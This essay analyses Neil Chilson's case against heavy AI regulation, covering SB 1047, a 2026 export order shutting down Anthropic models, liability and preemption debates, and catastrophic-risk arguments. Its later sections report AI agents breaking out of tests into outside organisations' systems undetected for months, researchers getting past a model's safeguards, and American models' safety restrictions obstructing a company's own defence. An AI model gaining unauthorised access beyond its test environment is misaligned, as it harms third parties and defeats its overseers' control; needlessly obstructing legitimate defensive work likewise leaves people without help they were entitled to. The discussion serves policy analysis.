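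His two arguments also leave legislators few options. A statute that prescribes exact technical practices depends on knowledge that nobody has, while one that requires only reasonable care, as SB 1047 did, gives enforcers the discretion he fears. Legislators could narrow that discretion with clearer definitions, or with exemptions for companies that follow a recognised standard. Chilson would rather rely on existing tort and consumer protection law, but that law also depends on broad standards and ambitious prosecutors. He compares the FTC's mandate, to prevent "unfair or deceptive" practices, to the vague language of SB 1047.

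### The order against Anthropic

The federal government tested these ideas in June 2026. At the start of the month, the White House set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show advanced models to the government before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that reviews could last up to 30 days and that the executive order expressly said it created no mandatory licensing. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

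The order came in a letter on a Friday evening, according to Saunders's newsletter post *AIPolitics 21*. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had got past Fable's safeguards and alerted the White House. The administration said it had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that the fault was minor and that other widely available models could do the same thing. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later.

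Chilson and Thierer saw this as more than a defeat for Anthropic. By Saunders' account, they argued that the government had shown it could force a model off the market and require a licence for its return, which amounts to the advance approval that Anthropic had spent a year requesting. That precedent would remain even though the controls might lapse. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* made the same case, adding that companies now longed for a more predictable legal process. Saunders finds the theory too tidy because it assumes a great deal of foresight during a chaotic week. But a precedent set by mistake can still last, so the warning doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

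Thierer also objected to the politics, saying in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". Another R Street commentary described the directive as the mandatory approval regime the White House had just disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary one.

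The episode supports Chilson's claim that a determined regulator can do a lot with seemingly limited authority. Congress had not passed a law like SB 1047, but officials used a power designed for exports to switch off an American product in America. The episode also counts against the idea that having fewer AI statutes keeps officials in check. Two days before the letter, Anthropic had asked for a power to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process. A statute with standards of evidence and a right of appeal might have slowed the government down. Chilson fears that the same statute would make such orders routine.

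### Preemption as central control

Chilson's own programme includes a good deal of central power, which on its face is control from above. He has called for "muscular executive action" and for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to restrain the states.

Chilson could reply that a federal law that only stops states from regulating model developers reduces control over them and does not direct anyone's research. Developers also tend to sell the same model nationwide, so one strict state can in effect set the rules for the rest. He also told Issues in Science and Technology that fifty comprehensive state laws would be hard to comply with.

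Chilson's argument about knowledge favours letting states experiment. Utah's learning laboratory, which he admires, is a state experiment, and other legislatures can copy it or avoid its mistakes. Preemption that left such programmes alone and barred only duties on developers would preserve more of this learning than a blanket ban on state AI laws. His argument about incentives is a harder problem for preemption. An administration strong enough to sweep aside state laws would attract lobbyists and ambitious officials, and companies would have to win over only one government.

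The administration took up the cause in December 2025, when President Trump ordered a crackdown on state AI laws, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported. Six months later it shut down Fable and Mythos. An executive with enough power to curb state AI laws may also use that power for shutdowns like these.

The president's power to do this is also disputed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center holds that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Preemption by Congress would avoid that objection, but Congress might attach rules that Chilson dislikes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, Londono (2026) sees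 support among members for heavy regulation. He expects the threat of a presidential veto to push them towards lighter rules.

### Control by companies

Companies can also exert control from above, as governments do. A company whose model answers questions for hundreds of millions of people decides what the model will discuss and whom it will serve, and users have no vote. Chilson's answer is competition, and he points to the many developers who have caught up with earlier leaders and to open models, which a dissatisfied customer can run without the developer's consent.

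The shutdown of Fable gave Chilson's argument some support. Saunders reports that the Chinese company Zhipu released an open model, GLM-5.2, within a day, so customers had an alternative. But according to a tracker Saunders also cites, the best publicly available AI became less capable that day for the first time, so the alternatives were not as good as Fable.

Competition also protects customers better than it protects bystanders. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can switch to another, but the victim of a fraud committed with a chatbot never chose it and can't put pressure on its maker by switching. By Chilson's own account of pollution, a rule may have to place the cost of such harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

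### Abundance without superintelligence

More than one side uses the word "abundance." The journalist Derek Thompson coined the phrase "abundance agenda" in 2022 and wrote the book *Abundance* (2025) with Ezra Klein. Their movement generally presents itself as a campaign to make it easier to build homes and power lines. *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a critique from the left in The New Republic, argues that the movement has a pro-AI undercurrent and cites an AI lobbyist who went on to found a group aligned with it.

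Pethokoukis (2026), by contrast, criticises calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, he attributes these calls to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a ban in September 2026, along with a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman say the bill is a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

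Someone can consistently want both abundance and the ban on superintelligence. If superintelligence would kill everyone, it would end human problem-solving, so anyone who values problem-solving would have good reason to forbid it. Chilson rejects that premise in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares. He therefore disagrees with pro-abundance supporters of a ban mostly about what superintelligence would do, and contrasting abundance with control can't settle that question.

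### Capacity without heavy rules

Rosner and Bakir's complaint that the choice between innovation and regulation is false applies here too. A proposal called radical optionality tries to avoid the choice by having governments start now to build their ability to act on AI, for example by hiring experts and gathering information, while holding off on heavy rules until they know more.

Giving the government its own technical experts ought to appeal to someone who worries about how little officials know. In June 2026 the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a fault in Fable was serious and whether other models shared it. Officials with their own testing staff could have checked both claims before they acted. Chilson's argument about incentives is a reason for caution, because it suggests that an agency with expert staff and emergency powers will look for occasions to use them. Legislators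 could address part of that concern by funding the expertise first and requiring a separate vote for any new power.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures that only preserve options "are not enough". He writes that safety advocates, including his own company, have so far concentrated on such measures, including transparency laws and the collection of data on jobs, which had felt like all that was possible. Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI to go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in that time, so the harm may be done before the government can use the options it has preserved.

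## Correcting harm afterwards, and harm that cannot be corrected

Amodei's worry about delay applies even more strongly to courts, which usually act only after someone has suffered harm. Chilson still relies on them, and would leave most AI harms to laws that already apply to everyone. He would write new rules for particular uses of AI instead of for models, and hold the companies that choose those uses responsible for the results.

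### Existing law first

Chilson told Issues in Science and Technology that many of the roughly one thousand AI bills state legislators introduced in early 2025 dealt with problems that other law already covered. Tricking a pensioner out of her savings is fraud, whether or not the swindler uses AI to clone a voice. An employer who screens out applicants by race breaks civil rights law, whether a manager or a program does the screening. Under tort law, the victim of someone else's carelessness can sue for compensation. The FTC can act a little earlier, against practices that are likely to harm consumers as well as those that already have.

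Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, defended a White House outline for a federal AI law against the charge that it would give AI companies immunity. He replied that the outline would keep general tort law and other "generally applicable laws" in force. These include civil rights statutes, although he doesn't mention them. He does want Congress to block new state laws that hold developers liable for harm that third parties cause, which is narrower than immunity.

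### Deployers before developers

A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a deployer puts it to a particular use. Chilson and Smith hold that a model poses no inherent risk to consumers until someone applies it to a purpose, so liability should fall mainly on the deployer. Because nobody can foresee every use, they expect developers who face broad liability to restrict their models too much and stop them from discussing contentious subjects. Small and open-source developers would suffer most, since they can least afford lawsuits. As an example to follow, they point to New York's law on deepfakes, which targets the people who make and spread harmful images, not the makers of image generators.

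This fits Chilson's view that the law should place the cost of a harm on whoever can prevent it at the least expense. A hospital that uses a model to read scans can compare its results with those of its own radiologists, which the developer can't do. But suppose a hundred hospitals buy the same model and it has a hidden flaw. Each hospital would have to find the flaw for itself, while the developer could fix it once for all of them, so under Chilson's own principle the developer should bear the cost.

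Chilson and Smith also suggested a statute limiting developers' liability for damage that third parties do with their models, and another exempting developers from other regulatory requirements if they follow light-touch practices. The limit on liability appears to go further than the White House outline that Chilson later defended, which by his account did not recommend immunity from general tort law. He could reply that courts seldom hold a toolmaker liable for a criminal's misuse of the tool, so the statute would only confirm existing practice. Even then, the statute would matter most in doubtful cases, where a court might otherwise have found the developer careless.

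### Utah's agreement with ElizaChat

The company ElizaChat made the teenagers' mental health app that Chilson praises. Its deal with Utah is an example of a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision and on agreed terms. The deal led to a 2025 law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what their suppliers may do with users' health information.

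Chilson and Smith want a federal version. A company would apply to a central office, which would match it with the agencies that regulate its product and help them write a time-limited agreement. The office would monitor the company while the agreement ran, keep a library of agreements for later applicants, and recommend changes to the law based on what it learned.

ElizaChat's case suits this method well. Utah knew who ran the app and which officials were responsible for it, and the company could change the software or switch it off. A bad answer to a suicidal teenager could still lead to a death that no court can undo, but the state could then investigate, compensate the family and make the company fix the app before more people died. The remedy is workable because Utah could survive the mistake and learn from it.

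Chilson's approach therefore depends on the unstated premise that people will notice a harm, trace it to someone a court can hold responsible, and repair it before it grows too large.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the damage they do. But a company can't pay more than it has, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that this weakens its incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model that might cause a $10 trillion disaster, and a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $100 billion on average. It would save the company only $1 billion, because bankruptcy caps its loss at $100 billion, so the company would do better to skip it.

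Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers can go bankrupt too. If the disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to sue. Shavell concluded that regulation works better where companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better where companies know more about the risks than regulators do. Chilson's doubts about what officials can know support only the second conclusion.

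*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) defends precaution more generally. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says many scholars of regulation accept precautionary rules where a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can calculate precisely. Regulators may then use a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He defended SB 1047 as a small step of this kind.

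Invented numbers show how maximin differs from ordinary weighing of costs and benefits:

| Policy | Value if the technology is controllable | Value if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −1,000 |
| Safety rule | 80 | −200 |

Maximin favours the rule because −200 is better than −1,000, even if the chance of the bad case is one in a billion. Someone who weighs each outcome by its probability would want the rule only if that chance were above about 2.4 percent. Tokson avoids the absurd cases by requiring the risk to be nontrivial, but this means estimating the size of the risk, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

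Tokson responds by citing a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. He also argues that forecasters can break the problem into parts that history can help them estimate: whether anyone will build superhuman AI, whether it will have the wrong goals, and whether it would then destroy humanity. If the chances were 50, 40 and 50 percent, each assuming the step before, the risk would be 10 percent. This method makes an estimate possible, but the estimate may not be reliable. Halving each guess would cut the risk to 1.25 percent, which is enough to reverse the decision in the example above.

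Maximin also supports modest rules more strongly than drastic ones. At worst, SB 1047 would probably have led to wasted money, delay and some abusive prosecutions, while a worldwide ban enforced by bombing data centres could lead to nuclear war.

Thierer's exception for catastrophic or irreversible harm may already cover Tokson's argument. If so, they disagree mainly about whether an AI disaster is a real possibility. Chilson addresses that question in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

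### Chilson's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Chilson objects that this definition assumes their conclusion, because it makes any sufficiently intelligent system an agent that reshapes the world. He points out that an economist can understand a market without directing it, and that Google Maps can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in their online supplement that good prediction sometimes requires action, such as running an experiment. Chilson replies that this only means a system that can't act will predict some things badly.

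He is right about the definition, but the book's argument doesn't depend on it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the book's separate claim that training a system to succeed also trains it to "want". The word refers to behavior and doesn't imply feelings. A chess engine, for example, protects its queen because doing so helps it win, so it behaves as though it wanted to win. If that is how goals arise, the danger depends on what companies train their systems to do.

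Chilson next argues that language models are "prediction without steering", in that they continue a sequence of words but neither pursue goals nor act in the world. This describes a model that has only been through the initial stage of training, where it learns to predict text. Developers now usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. They give it a task and tools such as a web browser, let it make many attempts, and score the results. They then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the successful steps more likely.

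Chilson knows that companies build agents out of language models, but he argues that the parts that set goals, plan and act use traditional, interpretable techniques and are therefore "crafted, not grown". Some parts do fit that description. Engineers write the program that carries out the model's commands, and they decide which files it may open. But the model usually chooses the next step, and it learned how to choose during training. OpenAI had trained its Deep Research tool this way by February 2025, so Chilson's claim was out of date when the review appeared. The authors' point about opacity therefore applies to agents too, because nobody can read a model's hundreds of billions of weights and work out what it will do in a new situation.

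His argument about complex systems is more interesting. He says that markets, like AI, predict and steer, and that they have made people richer even though nobody fully understands or controls them. A powerful AI would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to its actions. It could not reliably predict those reactions, because the only way to find out what some systems will do is to let them run. It would be one actor among many, with no more chance of perfect control than a human planner has.

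Yudkowsky and Soares answer parts of this. They expect other AI systems to collude with one another instead of protecting people, and they say humanity is not good at responding to shocks. They also think a superintelligence would design its technology with enough margin to work despite what it didn't know. Kraus finds none of these answers conclusive. He argues that imperfectly aligned systems might still be reliable enough to prevent widespread collusion, and that job losses or AI-assisted attacks might alarm the public well before superintelligence arrived.

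Tokson's examples from biology weaken Chilson's argument because they show that destroying a complex system takes much less knowledge than steering it. Invasive animals have wiped out native species even though ecosystems adapt to intruders. Humans have raised the extinction rate to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level without being able to predict how ecosystems behave. Chilson's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI could control the world precisely, but it does little to rule out enormous damage.

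Chilson's objection to the remedy is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it a crime to continue the research, and they would have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres by sabotage or air strikes, even at the risk of nuclear war. They say this would make little difference to most people's daily lives or to the power of states. Chilson calls the proposal "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and says it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. Their assurance about state power is hard to believe, since governments would need to know who owned advanced chips everywhere and be ready to use force. But these objections don't make the danger less real, and a duty to report incidents wouldn't require such measures.

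### What happened in 2026

As SB 1047 approached its final votes in 2024, Chilson wrote in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* that there was "exactly zero evidence" that models above the bill's computing-power threshold posed some special risk that tort and consumer protection law did not already sufficiently constrain. Proof that the largest models are dangerous would therefore not refute his claim if those laws could contain the danger.

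The danger is now much better documented. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it was so good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). According to the Civitas Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and an OpenAI model and found that an attacker with little skill could use them to carry out extensive cyberattacks. These findings about particular models don't show that risk begins at any given amount of computing power, but they do concern the most advanced models, the kind SB 1047 targeted.

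It is harder to say whether existing law is enough. No statute required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, so a company facing ordinary legal and commercial pressures did take a costly precaution. An article in Lawfare reports that Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others used a private version of the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them, and suggests that a few weeks' head start might have been enough. It warns that biological threats would be different, because vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare. A developer also cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

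Tort law is also hard to enforce against some of the people who misuse AI. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September report by Anthropic about criminals and state-sponsored groups that used its models in efforts to design bombs and deadly pathogens. A victim is unlikely to collect damages from a foreign intelligence service. The developer would often be the only party the victim could recover damages from, and Chilson and Smith would limit the developer's liability.

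In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during internal tests. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that the intrusions had gone unnoticed for months. These are containment failures, in which a system under test reaches computers outside the test. They are hard to reconcile with Chilson's picture of models that can't act, and the long delay in detecting them counts against the premise that people will notice harm in time.

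Other parts of his approach worked better. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and announced it. OpenAI investigated and then changed its testing and monitoring, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports. No separate deployer was involved, so OpenAI would have been responsible under a rule that holds the most direct cause of harm responsible. But the correction came in time because the damage was limited, and the same steps would have been little use after an attack that shut down hospitals.

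One detail of the episode strongly supports Chilson. Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that when Hugging Face tried to defend itself using American models, their safety restrictions got in the way, and the company turned to Chinese open-source AI. Chilson and Smith had warned that excessive restrictions would make the best models less useful. However, they attributed such restrictions to the threat of lawsuits, and companies evidently impose them even without the broad liability the two men feared.

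The July failures are a problem for both sides of the argument about approval. In May, Koopman and Frazier (2026), colleagues of Chilson's at the Abundance Institute, had argued that predictions of catastrophe had failed and that safety had improved through deployment. But developers who rely on deployment to find problems can't catch a failure that happens inside a laboratory before deployment. A regulator who inspects models only before release could miss it too. Rules for this kind of harm would have to cover how developers test their models, which licences to sell and rules on use don't cover.

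### What Chilson has said since

Chilson still opposes approval before release. In his newsletter post *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), he points to the FDA's delay in approving beta blockers, a class of heart drug. They reached Americans three years after Europeans, and he cites estimates that the delay caused thousands of deaths a year. But he concedes that AI models have "some dangerous uses", and he accepts voluntary testing, technical standards and rapid responses to concrete threats. He also considers it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

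Two days after the order against Anthropic in June, Chilson and Thierer went further in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026) and asked Congress for "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian authorities in charge. They wanted this partly to restrain officials who had just forced a product off the market without a public explanation. But a law on frontier model safety would be about models themselves, which is in tension with what Chilson and Smith said fifteen months earlier, that models pose no inherent consumer risk until someone applies them.

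Others besides Chilson also reconsidered what Congress should do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the Mythos announcement, including among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months. Like Chilson, the policy writer Dean Ball thought the June order was incomprehensibly strict, but in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* he also called the earlier system "implausibly laissez-faire" for the level of risk.

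In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set up a national, risk-based framework for developing and deploying advanced AI, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's full name refers to independent evaluation and reporting. Duties of that kind could apply while a model is still in testing, without making its developer wait for permission to release it. Chilson's case against licensing gives him no strong reason to oppose such duties, and he has some reason to want them because he calls for clear standards.
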